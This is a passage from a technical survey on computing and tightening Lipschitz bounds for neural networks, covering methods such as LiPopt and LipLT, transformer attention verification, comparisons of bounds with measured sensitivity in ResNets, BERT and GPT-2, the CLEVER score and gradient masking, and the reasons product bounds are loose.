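Both terms on the right are non-negative whenever the slopes lie between 0 and 1. LiPopt finds proofs of this kind automatically. It writes the candidate bound minus the polynomial as a weighted sum of products of factors such as sᵢ and 1 − sᵢ, and uses a linear program to find the non-negative weights that give the smallest bound.

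Products with more factors give bounds that are at least as tight and converge to the polynomial's true maximum. That maximum can still exceed the Lipschitz constant, because the activation slopes in a real network cannot vary independently. Latorre and colleagues' theory requires activation functions without kinks, which excludes ReLU, but the bound still applies to ReLU because its slope is 0 or 1 everywhere except at the kink.

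For a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the linear program has about 1.5 million coefficients when it uses products of two factors and about 930 million when it uses products of three. Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers by leaving out products of neurons that the network does not connect. This helps most with convolutional networks and networks in which many weights are zero. According to *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022), LiPopt's three-factor program ran out of memory on a trained network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons.

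### Loop transformation

The 2023 paper by Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues introduced LipLT, which requires only matrix norms. Its starting point is that ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The first half is linear, so it can be merged with the weight matrices around it. The second half has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. For one hidden layer this gives

L ≤ ½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖‖W₀‖.

The norm of a product of matrices cannot exceed the product of their norms, so this bound is never larger than the product bound. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), W₁W₀ is zero and the bound is 1, the exact constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), W₁W₀ is 2 and the bound is also 2.

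LipLT can also account for some of the cancellation in residual connections. The addition rule gives x − ReLU(x) a bound of 2. Writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2 turns the expression into x/2 − |x|/2, and the same rule then gives 1, which is the exact constant.

In deeper networks, the method expands the output into a sum with one term for each activation layer and one entirely linear term. It directly computes the norms of products of several weight matrices. For a network with L layers, it must compute about L² norms instead of L, but a parallel implementation on graphics processors keeps the running time proportional to depth.

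LipLT can lower the product bound by a factor of at most 2^h in a plain chain with h hidden layers, because half of each ReLU still contributes through the norms of the individual layers.

The table gives published network sizes, running times and improvements, where the improvement is the product bound divided by the new bound. The networks differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

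| Method | Network | Running time | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqLip | 4 layers, 20 neurons each | no figure given | 1.5 |
| SeqLip | 10 layers, 20 neurons each | no figure given | 7.8 |
| SeqLip, estimated | 10-layer convolutional network | no figure given | 5.4 |
| SeqLip, estimated | AlexNet | no figure given | 6.6 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 735 s | plotted only |
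| LipSDP-Neuron, split | 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 708 s | plotted only |
| LipSDP-Layer, split | 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 216 s | plotted only |
| LipLT | 4 convolutional and 3 dense layers, digits | proportional to depth | 6.6 |
| LipLT | 6 convolutional and 2 dense layers, CIFAR-10 | proportional to depth | 6.0 |
| LipLT | 8 convolutional and 2 dense layers, Tiny-ImageNet | proportional to depth | 34 |

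The LipLT figures come from networks that were trained to have small LipLT bounds, so an ordinary network might benefit less.

Bounding the difference between two class scores directly gives a tighter result than multiplying a bound for the whole network by √2. For the CIFAR-10 network, √2 times the product bound is 139.75. LipLT lowers this to 23.43, and bounding the score differences directly lowers it to an average of 11.26. Certifying the standard radius of 36/255 then requires a margin of about 1.6, compared with 19.7 under the product bound.

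This network had a certified accuracy of 64.2% at that radius. GloRo, a training method based on the product bound, reached 58.4% with the same architecture. The tighter bound may not account for the whole gain, because GloRo was more accurate on unaltered images (77.0% against 74.8%) and the two methods train with different loss functions. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, the LipLT network's certified accuracy was 18.0% and GloRo's was 22.4%, although the paper describes its results there as on par with the best.

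### Exact methods for small ReLU networks

SeqLip, LipSDP and LipLT all bound the Lipschitz constant of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) by 2, because none of them uses the fact that the two neurons are never on together. Splitting the input range at zero fixes this, since only one neuron is on for positive x and only the other for negative x. The constant is then 1 on each side, and therefore on the whole line.

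Branch-and-bound methods such as *LipBaB* compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over each part of the input region and keep splitting the parts with the highest bounds. When the highest remaining bound equals the steepest slope found so far, that value is the exact constant. If the search stops early, the highest remaining bound is still a valid upper bound.

Jordan and Dimakis instead express the problem as a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for each neuron that could be either on or off. Constraints tie these variables to the network's input, so the program excludes combinations that no input can produce. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) classes both approaches as exponential-time algorithms. They are most practical for small networks, or for input regions so small that most neurons don't switch between on and off.

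### Propagating limits through a network

Interval propagation takes less computation to find out which neurons can change state. It starts with the permitted range of each input value and calculates a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. A ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 if its range is entirely positive and 0 if its range is entirely negative, so only neurons whose range includes zero have an uncertain slope. Fewer uncertain slopes mean fewer possible Jacobians and a tighter local bound.

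Interval arithmetic treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same input. Suppose x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and two neurons both carry the value x. The difference between them is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The ranges can therefore widen rapidly from layer to layer.

Linear limits avoid some of this error. Each neuron gets one linear function of the input that is never above its value and another that is never below it, so identical contributions cancel when they are subtracted. A ReLU neuron that may be on or off still requires an approximation. If its input v ranges from −1 to 1, the tightest linear upper limit is (v + 1)/2, which is 0.5 too high at v = 0.

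Shi, Wang and colleagues' 2022 method applies such limits to the calculation of the Jacobian to obtain a local Lipschitz bound. Sampling methods such as CLEVER estimate the local Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points, but their estimates are not guaranteed bounds.

The same technique can certify a prediction without a Lipschitz constant. If the lower bound on the margin is positive throughout a ball around an input, no change within that ball can alter the prediction. Most work on verifying transformers uses this method.

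### What happens at attention

Most methods for tightening a global bound rely on fixed weight matrices and on activation functions that act on each number separately, so they can handle a transformer's dense sublayers but not its attention. As *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains, an attention layer consists mainly of two matrix multiplications and a softmax. One multiplication combines queries with keys and the other combines attention weights with values, and all four depend on the input.

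Suppose we know only that x is at least a and y is at least b. Then (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative, which gives the linear lower limit

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

The other ends of the two ranges give a second lower limit and two upper limits in the same way. If x and y both range from 0 to 1, these limits place xy between 0 and 0.5 at x = y = 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. The error is proportional to the product of the two ranges' widths, so doubling both widths quadruples it. Each attention score sums one such product for every entry of the query, so the errors can accumulate.

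Softmax loosens the bound further if the verifier bounds each attention weight separately. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10 and scores between −1 and 1. The weights sum to one, so the output is always 10. But each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88, so bounding the weights separately allows any output from 2.4 to 17.6.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) avoids this loss by bounding the weighted sum as a whole. Given a fixed coefficient for each token and a range for each score, it finds the exact minimum of the coefficients' attention-weighted average. Raising a token's score moves this average towards that token's coefficient, so at the minimum, tokens with coefficients below the average have their highest possible scores and tokens with coefficients above it have their lowest. After sorting the n tokens by coefficient, the method has to check only about n combinations of highest and lowest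 scores, instead of 2ⁿ.

This lower limit is the highest that any valid method can give using only the coefficients and score ranges. It may still be pessimistic, because the scores all depend on the same tokens and may not be able to reach their extremes together.

### How far transformer verification has come

Early work includes *Robustness Verification for Transformers* by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) and *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* by Bonaert and colleagues (2021). Later methods tighten the same kinds of approximation by optimising the slopes of the linear bounds for each input, replacing linear bounds on softmax with curved convex ones, or splitting the region and verifying each part separately.

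Exact certificates for ReLU networks do not carry over directly to attention layers. A ReLU network consists of a finite number of linear pieces, so a search can in principle examine them all. Attention is curved, so linear bounds on it retain some error on every region of non-zero size. Splitting a region reduces this error without eliminating it, and the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of input values that vary. The 2026 paper on ReLU-catalysed refinement still describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage, in contrast to the extensive work on simpler networks.

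## How far are the bounds from measured sensitivity?

The ratio of a Lipschitz bound to the measured sensitivity of the same network ranges from about 3 for a small dense network to about 10⁴⁰ for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. For a single attention layer, the ratio depends heavily on which inputs researchers test. The true Lipschitz constant is at least the measured sensitivity and at most the proven bound.

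### Measuring from below

The norm of the Jacobian at an actual input is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For large layers, the Jacobian is too big to write out. The input and output of an attention layer in BERT each have 768 entries per token, so for 100 tokens the Jacobian has 76,800 rows and as many columns, or about 5.9 billion entries. Castin and colleagues therefore estimate its norm with the same power iteration used for weight matrices, with the Jacobian J in place of W. For an input change u of length 1, software can compute Ju, a Jacobian-vector product, alongside an ordinary run of the network, and then Jᵀ(Ju), a vector-Jacobian product, with the backward pass used in training.

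Stopping early could invalidate a certificate, but it is harmless here because the length of Ju is used only as a lower bound on the sensitivity. The length of Jᵀ(Ju), however, approaches the square of the norm. Castin and colleagues state this correctly in their main text, but their appendix gives the limit as the norm itself. Anyone who followed the appendix would report 900 for a layer whose norm is 30.

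One input gives only a local value, so the next step is to take the maximum over many inputs. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) measured sensitivity as the largest Jacobian norm over the training data. For ImageNet, this means computing 1.2 million Jacobians of 1,000 by 150,528 entries, which takes almost as much computation as training the network. They therefore used random subsets for ResNet50 and checked the error from using subsets on the smaller ResNet18. For ResNet18, the maximum was about 279 over the full training set, compared with an average of 249 for subsets of 200,000 images and 221 for subsets of 50,000.

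Comparing pairs of inputs is simpler than computing Jacobian norms but gives a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In a small dense network, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of training examples was 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. The ratio for a distant pair averages over the steep and flat stretches between the two points, so it can miss a short steep one.

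### Searching for worse inputs

Khromov and Singh searched for inputs where the network is more sensitive than it is on the training data. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error while keeping the total change within a limit. They attacked convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, running 1,000 steps per image with a Euclidean limit of 0.5. The width in the table is the number of channels in the first layer.

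| Width | Largest Jacobian norm, training images | Largest Jacobian norm, attacked images | Largest output change per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

The PGD attack raised the largest Jacobian norm in three of the six networks, by at most 4.5%, and lowered it in the other three. Khromov and Singh conclude that attacked images add little to the measurement. But PGD looks for inputs that the network misclassifies, and the network's output may change faster at other inputs. Maximising the Jacobian norm directly would be a harder test of their conclusion.

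Castin and colleagues tried to maximize the Jacobian norm of attention layers by gradient ascent, but the norm has many local maxima and the search got stuck in them. They got higher values by constructing inputs from their theory.

### Dense and convolutional networks

For a network with only two inputs, a grid can cover the whole domain. Khromov and Singh trained a dense network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 45 points from three overlapping classes. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 on a grid of a million points, spaced about 0.01 apart, over the whole square. The training points therefore gave a value within 6% of the grid's. The product bound was 389.1, or 2.7 times the grid's value.

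They explain that the network is steepest near its decision boundaries, and that many training points in this example lie close to a boundary. They argue that adversarial examples exist because real images also lie close to boundaries, so measurements at real images should come close to the true constant too. This is plausible, but no one can check it on a grid for an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs.

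For ResNet50, the product bound was about 10⁴⁰ times the measured sensitivity. It was already on the order of 10²⁷ before training. Khromov and Singh give every pooling layer a constant of 1, but ResNet50's max pooling has overlapping windows and a constant of 2, so the bound should be twice as large, a negligible difference at this scale.

To check whether the measurement had missed more sensitive inputs, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images at which ResNet18 had the highest Jacobian norms. The norms at the averaged images were higher overall, but by less than a factor of 2, and the product bound was still tens of orders of magnitude larger.

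No valid global bound for ResNet18 can be below its measured value of 279. Even a bound of 279 would certify a radius of only about 0.005 at a margin of 2, in the units of the network's input. Certifying the standard radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 56. Local bounds could certify larger radii around images where the network is less steep.

### Training, width and depth

Both the bound and the measured sensitivity rise during training. In a dense network with 256 hidden neurons, the measured value grew 63-fold and the bound 66-fold, so the bound's looseness (its ratio to the measured value) hardly changed. With 65,536 hidden neurons, the measured value grew 40-fold and the bound 10-fold, so the looseness fell to a quarter of its initial value. Khromov and Singh nevertheless describe the two values as drifting apart.

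The bound for ResNet50 became looser during training. According to trends fitted to the last 30 of 90 epochs (passes through the data), it rose about 19-fold while the measured sensitivity rose by about 22%.

Part of this growth reflects larger scores. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Applying softmax to the scores of a trained network greatly reduced its measured sensitivity. Larger scores also mean larger margins, so a rise in sensitivity does not by itself make a network less robust.

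The effect of width is less regular. In the CIFAR-10 networks above, measured sensitivity rose from 148 at width 5 to 756 at width 10, then fell to 106 at width 40. The peak is close to the width, between 11 and 12, at which the network has as many weights as there are training images. Networks of about this size can only just fit the data, and only with sharp bends, whereas wider ones can fit it more smoothly. The test error follows a similar curve, known as double descent. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the product bound rose and fell in the same way, but in dense networks it began to rise again at the largest widths.

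Greater depth makes the bound looser. For trained dense networks with 64 neurons per layer, Khromov and Singh's fitted trends imply that doubling the depth multiplies the bound by about 10 and the measured sensitivity by about 4, so the bound becomes about 2.5 times looser. Before training, doubling the depth raised the bound by 23% and cut the measured sensitivity by 83%, which made the bound about seven times looser. These trends cover networks with at most five hidden layers, so they are weak evidence about a network as deep as ResNet50.

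The measured sensitivity can also change while the bound stays almost the same. When Khromov and Singh added the largest Jacobian norm to the training loss as a penalty, the error on test data fell but the product bound hardly changed, so comparing bounds would not have revealed the improvement.

The same paper also measured the sensitivity of a 12-layer vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet images, but gave no bound for it because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded.

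### Attention layers in BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues' bound for an attention layer grows with √n, where n is the number of tokens. To test whether the layer's sensitivity grows the same way on real text, they took passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they cut ten sequences, ran them through BERT or GPT-2, and recorded the vectors entering a chosen attention layer. They then measured that layer's Jacobian norm at those vectors, with all 12 heads included.

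In BERT and in a GPT-2 model with random weights, the norm grew roughly as n^(1/4). That rate gives an increase of about 2.7 times from 2 to 100 tokens, compared with 7.1 times for √n. It appeared in different layers, with and without causal masking. The measurements stop at 100 tokens, and the rate may not hold over the thousands of tokens that current language models process.

They then constructed inputs with one token on its own and all the others at a single point, the arrangement that gives their theoretical lower bound. The norm grew as √n on these inputs. For BERT, the constructed tokens were about as long as those from real text, with lengths of 15.5 in the standard version and 21.5 in the masked one. A whole BERT model may not be able to become this sensitive, because its earlier layers may never produce such tokens from any text.

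The result for the random GPT-2 is weaker. Castin and colleagues had to use tokens of length 100 to get √n growth, and shorter tokens gave slower growth. But layer normalisation in this untrained network gives every token a length of about 27.7, so the constructed inputs could never reach the attention layer.

On ordinary text, by contrast, the trained GPT-2's norm sometimes grew faster than √n. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds for tokens up to a fixed length R. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and this made the average token length vary with the number of tokens. The measured growth therefore reflects both the added tokens and the change in R, which enters the bound as R².

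### Three attention bounds and a measured norm

Yudin and colleagues compared three bounds with the exact Jacobian norm of each attention head in ViT-B, a 12-layer vision transformer, using images from CIFAR-100. They calculated the Specformer bound, Castin and colleagues' bound, and their own local bound, which uses the attention weights. They computed the exact norm by building each head's full Jacobian and applying power iteration. They report that their own bound was the closest and that the Specformer bound was far from tight. They show the values only as colours on a logarithmic scale, so the comparison ranks the bounds but doesn't give precise ratios.

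Two details of the experiment limit what the ranking shows. The bounds are averages over the whole validation set, while the exact norms are averages over 100 images. More importantly, Yudin and colleagues trained this model with JaSMin, a penalty that lowers the softmax term in their own bound. The other two bounds do not contain that term, so the penalty does not directly lower them. A model trained without the penalty would have been a fairer test.

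In their 2025 paper, they also measured the whole transformer except for the layer that turns image patches into tokens. They used power iteration to find its Jacobian norm at every evaluation image. JaSMin reduced these norms considerably, while Specformer's penalty on the weight norms barely changed their average. They give no bound for the whole network, so we don't know how loose one would be.

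The lower norms came with somewhat higher accuracy under attack. For input changes of up to 2/255 in the maximum norm, a four-step PGD attack left the ordinary model with 26.9% accuracy and one of the JaSMin models with 33.5%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy was only 2.1% and 3.7%, so both models are far less robust than the PGD results suggest.

### The figures side by side

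All values below use the Euclidean norm, which for attention covers all entries of all tokens together. The ten-layer network is the one Scaman and Virmaux used to test SeqLip, and the three-token layer is the earlier example with tokens at 0, 10 and −10.

| Scope | Network or layer | Bound | Measured sensitivity | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Dense, 2 hidden layers, 2 inputs | 389 | 144 | 2.7 |
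| Network | Dense, 10 layers, 2 inputs, product bound | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |
| Network | Dense, 10 layers, 2 inputs, SeqLip | 2,463 | 17.1 | 144 |
| Network | ResNet18, ImageNet | no figure given | 279 | tens of orders of magnitude |
| Network | ResNet50, ImageNet | plotted only | plotted only | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Network | ViT-B without patch layer, CIFAR-100 | none | plotted only | unknown |
| Layer | Attention, 3 tokens, local bound | 134 | 67 | 2 |
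| Layer | Attention, 3 tokens, √n bound | 625 | 67 | 9.3 |
| Layer | BERT attention, real text | grows as √n | grows about as n^(1/4) | grows about as n^(1/4) |
| Layer | BERT attention, constructed inputs | grows as √n | grows as √n | does not grow with n |
| Layer | ViT-B attention heads, three bounds | plotted only | plotted only | plotted only |

The figures for layers cannot stand in for figures for networks, because looseness can compound from layer to layer.

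### CLEVER and hidden gradients

One response to such loose bounds is to put a measurement into the certificate formula instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a score of this kind, called CLEVER. The method samples random points around an input and computes the gradient of the margin at each. It then estimates the local Lipschitz constant using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that infers the maximum of a quantity from the largest values in repeated samples. The score is the margin divided by this estimate. It doesn't depend on any particular attack, works for large networks, and agreed with the size of the changes that strong attacks needed.

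Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee it. His counterexample adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. Rounding each input to a multiple of 1/255 doesn't change images stored with that precision, but it makes the output piecewise constant, so the gradient is zero at almost every random sample. CLEVER would then give the network an extremely high robustness score, although it is as easy to fool as before.

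A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is intended only for functions that have one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. Suppose a network has one input and the ramps cover a millionth of its range. A thousand random samples have a 99.9% chance of missing every ramp, in which case every sampled gradient is zero and so is CLEVER's estimate. But the slope on the ramps, and therefore the true Lipschitz constant, is a million times that of the original network.

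The same failure can occur by accident. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they can round the gradient through a very flat part of an activation function to exactly zero. Goodfellow's main concern was that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. A user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients are hidden.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and it was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences presented at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, relied on it. Some defences masked their gradients unintentionally.

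Several of CLEVER's inventors responded later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which combines the score with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. This technique runs the network normally, rounding included, but replaces the rounding step with a smooth function when calculating gradients. The obvious choice is the identity, whose slope is 1. The gradients of the vulnerable network can then be measured again. The paper tests this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier.

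The reply deals with the rounding example and similar input transformations, but the user has to know which part of the network hides the gradients. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew about the problem and removed its cause. The corrected score is still estimated from samples, so it cannot certify a prediction.

### How much of the gap is missed sensitivity?

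Even without rounding, the regions where attention is steepest can be narrow. In the three-token example, the derivative is 67 at zero but exceeds 10 only within about 0.24 of zero, which is 2.4% of the range from −10 to 10. With real tokens of 768 entries, random sampling could easily miss such regions.

The BERT measurements suggest that this matters in practice. Sensitivity grew as n^(1/4) on real text and as √n on constructed inputs with tokens of similar length. Anyone who had tested only real text would have concluded that the bound became steadily looser as n increased. For the layer on its own, the bound seemed to loosen only because real text did not produce the higher sensitivity measured on the constructed inputs.

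For the two small dense networks with two inputs, fine grids covered the domain, so the measurements can have missed little sensitivity, and nearly all of the gap comes from the bound being loose. ResNet50 is too large for such a check, but even if its true constant were a million times the measured value, the product bound would still be about 10³⁴ times too high.

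## Why are the bounds loose?

The product bound is loose mainly because it combines the worst case of every layer, even when no single input produces all of them. Part of the gap between a bound and the measured sensitivity can also arise because the network really is that sensitive, but only at inputs unlike any real image or text. A better calculation of the Lipschitz constant closes only the part of the gap that comes from combining worst cases.

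### Loose proofs and distant worst cases

If a network computes ReLU(x) + 9·ReLU(x − 100) and only receives inputs between 0 and 1 in practice, its second neuron stays off and its slope on those inputs is 1. Above 100, both neurons are on and the slope is 10, which is the true Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The two weight matrices have norms √2 and √82, so the product bound is about 12.8.

The bound is 12.8 times the sensitivity on real inputs. A factor of 1.28 comes from the proof, and a factor of 10 comes from the distance between the real inputs and the steep region. Computing the global constant exactly would therefore only lower the ratio to 10. Lowering it to 1 requires a local bound, whose proof uses the fact that inputs lie between 0 and 1.

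Khromov and Singh make the same distinction when they define an "effective" Lipschitz constant, which covers only the data and its neighbourhood.

The kind of gap can depend on whether we look at one layer or the whole network. For layer normalisation alone, 316 is the true constant, although the layer's sensitivity approaches it only when a token's entries are nearly equal. If the earlier layers never produce such a token, the network as a whole may be much less sensitive. The factor of 316 then makes the product bound loose, and a proof that tracks which tokens can occur could remove it.

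### Misaligned directions

The bound for a single dense layer is usually exact. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* proves this for almost all square weight matrices followed by an activation function. The bound becomes loose when another weight matrix follows.

In the earlier example of a linear layer followed by batch normalisation, the matrices were diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), which multiply each coordinate by the corresponding number. The second matrix shrinks the direction that the first stretches, so the product bound is 100 but the true constant is 1.

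In general, let θ be the angle between the direction in which the first matrix's most-stretched vector comes out and the direction that the second matrix stretches most. These two directions are singular vectors of the matrices. Feeding in the vector that the first matrix stretches most shows that

‖W₂W₁‖ ≥ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · |cos θ|.

The product bound for two matrices is therefore loose by a factor of at most 1/|cos θ|, which is 2 when θ is 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, so the bound could be loose by a factor of up to about 28. The actual looseness also depends on the other singular values. For example, if a matrix stretches all directions equally, its alignment with neighbouring matrices doesn't affect how loose the bound is.

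*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* shows that when a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, the product of their norms equals the true constant of 1 only if every matrix stretches all directions equally. In a purely linear network, multiplying the matrices before taking the norm gives the exact constant, because stretching in one layer can cancel shrinking in another. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses such matrix products to tighten bounds for networks with activation functions, where the cancellation is only partial.

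### Products of random matrices

Random matrices show how quickly misalignment compounds. Take square matrices with N rows and N columns, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/N. This scaling preserves the squared length of a vector on average. If we multiply L of these matrices and let N grow, the squared singular values of the product follow the Fuss–Catalan distribution. *Bulk and soft-edge universality for singular values* (2014) gives its upper edge as

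(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L.

*Generating random density matrices* (2010) notes that this edge determines the largest eigenvalue for large matrices, so the square root of the edge is the norm of the product. With L = 1 the edge is 4, so each matrix has norm 2 and the product bound for L matrices is 2^L. With L = 24 the edge is 25²⁵/24²⁴, or 66.6, so the norm of the product is about 8.2, while the bound is 2^24.

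| Matrices | Product bound | Norm of the product | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 4.2 | 15 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 5.8 | 700 |
| 24 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 8.2 | 2.1 × 10⁶ |

The edge equals (L + 1)(1 + 1/L)^L, which is always slightly less than e(L + 1). The norm of the product therefore grows roughly as the square root of the depth, while the product bound doubles with every matrix. The formula requires N to be much larger than L, and it does not directly describe trained networks, because training can align the directions of successive layers.

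### Random ReLU networks

Similar results exist for networks with activation functions. One example is a ReLU network with d inputs, L hidden layers of N neurons each, and one output. The hidden weights have variance 2/N instead of 1/N because ReLU removes half of a vector's squared length on average. The output weights have variance 1.

Each square hidden matrix now has a norm of about 2√2. If N is much larger than d, the first matrix has a norm close to √2 and the row of output weights has length √N. The product bound is therefore about

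√(2N) · (2√2)^(L−1).

With one hidden layer, the bound is √(2N), which grows with the width N. But *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves that the true constant is of order √d with high probability, whatever the width and the biases. Widening the network loosens the bound without making the network more sensitive, because the input can move the hidden layer in only a few of its N directions at a time, and a random row of output weights is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

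For deeper networks, the upper bound still contained a factor of (3√2)^L, while the lower bound stayed at √d/4. With L = 24 hidden layers, that factor is about 10¹⁵, so it was unclear whether deep random networks become that sensitive.

*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Lipschitz constants of wide random ReLU networks do not grow exponentially with depth. Without biases, the Euclidean constant is of order √(d(1 + ln L)), where d is the input dimension and L is the number of hidden layers. Going from 1 to 24 hidden layers raises this expression by a factor of about 2, while the product bound rises by a factor of about 2.4 × 10¹⁰. With Gaussian biases, the paper's upper bound grows as the square root of the depth, still far slower than exponential growth.

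For networks without biases, the proof requires the layer width N to be at least of order dL⁶ln(eL), where d is the input dimension and L is the number of hidden layers. With 24 hidden layers, that is about 800 million neurons per layer for each input dimension, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore explains the pattern but doesn't certify any network of practical size.

A bound can exceed the gradient at a given input because the proof is loose or because another input has a much larger gradient. Dirksen and colleagues found that, in wide random networks, the gradient at a single fixed input is of order √d, within a factor of about √(ln(eL)) of the global constant. The worst input in these networks is therefore not much worse than an arbitrary one, and nearly all of the gap comes from looseness in the proof.

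### Activation slopes and impossible states

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both of its weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

One reason is that the product bound holds for every activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. As *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out, it doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slopes lie between 0 and 1. For example, the product bound for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is 2. This bound would be exact if we replaced ReLU with the absolute value, whose slope can also be −1, because the sum would become |x| + |−x| = 2|x|. With ReLU, the two neurons are never on at the same time, and their slopes would cancel if they were.

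In the earlier example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the proof has to use the range of slopes and also show that no input turns both neurons on.

The error can be unlimited. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* gives the example of two neurons in sequence:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is a million. But y is never negative, so the second neuron never turns on, and the true constant is zero.

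A network can also contain a neuron with a very large weight that responds only when an earlier neuron's value lies between, say, 5 and 6. The large weight has no effect if that value never exceeds 4, but it may dominate the network's Lipschitz constant if the value can reach 5.5. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which values the earlier layers can produce, which is hard to compute exactly in a deep network.

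### Biases

The product bound leaves out the biases, but these determine which neurons are on at the same time. The same paper proves that this effect can matter as much as the weights.

In a version of its example with 100 neurons, each neuron receives x plus a bias, and the output adds half of the neurons and subtracts the other half. Each weight matrix has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If all biases are 1, the neurons cancel everywhere and the true constant is zero. If the biases of the added neurons are −1 instead, only the 50 subtracted neurons are on when x is between −1 and 1, so the slope there is −50.

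Both networks have the same weights, so any method that uses only the weights must give a bound of at least 50 for both, even though one network's output doesn't depend on its input. This limitation applies to LipSDP, the semidefinite programming method that analyses all layers at once. The more elaborate global methods can avoid it only if they take biases into account.

### Rescaled neurons

Some looseness comes purely from which weights are used to represent the function. Because ReLU(1000x) equals 1000·ReLU(x), multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged.

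A network with two hidden neurons that outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), where each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight equal to 1, has a product bound of 1. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged, but the weight matrices become diag(1000, 1) and diag(0.001, 1). The second matrix still has norm 1 because of the other neuron, so the bound rises to 1,000. Rescaling can make the product bound of a ReLU network arbitrarily large in this way.

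This problem is easy to reduce by using an optimiser to find the scaling of each neuron that gives the smallest product bound. The resulting bound is valid for the original network because the rescaling doesn't change the function. The scaling also works in the proof for other activation functions that act on each number separately and have slopes between −1 and 1. It can't remove misalignment in general, because it stretches or shrinks individual neurons without rotating the space they span.

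### Residual connections

For a residual layer x + f(x), the addition rule gives a bound of 1 + ‖J‖, where J is the Jacobian of f. The layer reaches this bound only if J preserves the direction of the vector it stretches most, so that the contributions from x and f(x) point the same way.

Suppose f rotates a two-dimensional input by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by c. The input and f's output are then perpendicular, so their sum is √(1 + c²) times as long as the input. For c = 1 this factor is 1.41, while the addition rule gives 2. Over 24 identical layers, the true constant is 4,096 and the product bound is 16.8 million.

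The gap is also large when each block makes only a small correction to the signal. For c = 0.1, the addition rule gives 1.1 per layer and 9.8 over 24 layers, while the true values are 1.005 and 1.13. Small corrections perpendicular to the signal hardly change its length, but the addition rule adds the full length of each one, as if it pointed along the signal.

### Attention

Attention bounds multiply several quantities that can each be large without causing a large change in the output. For example, suppose an attention layer takes 196 tokens and has a value matrix W with ‖W‖ = 1 and a score matrix A equal to −(100/R²) times the identity. Two tokens are at one point at distance R from the origin, and the other 194 are at the opposite point.

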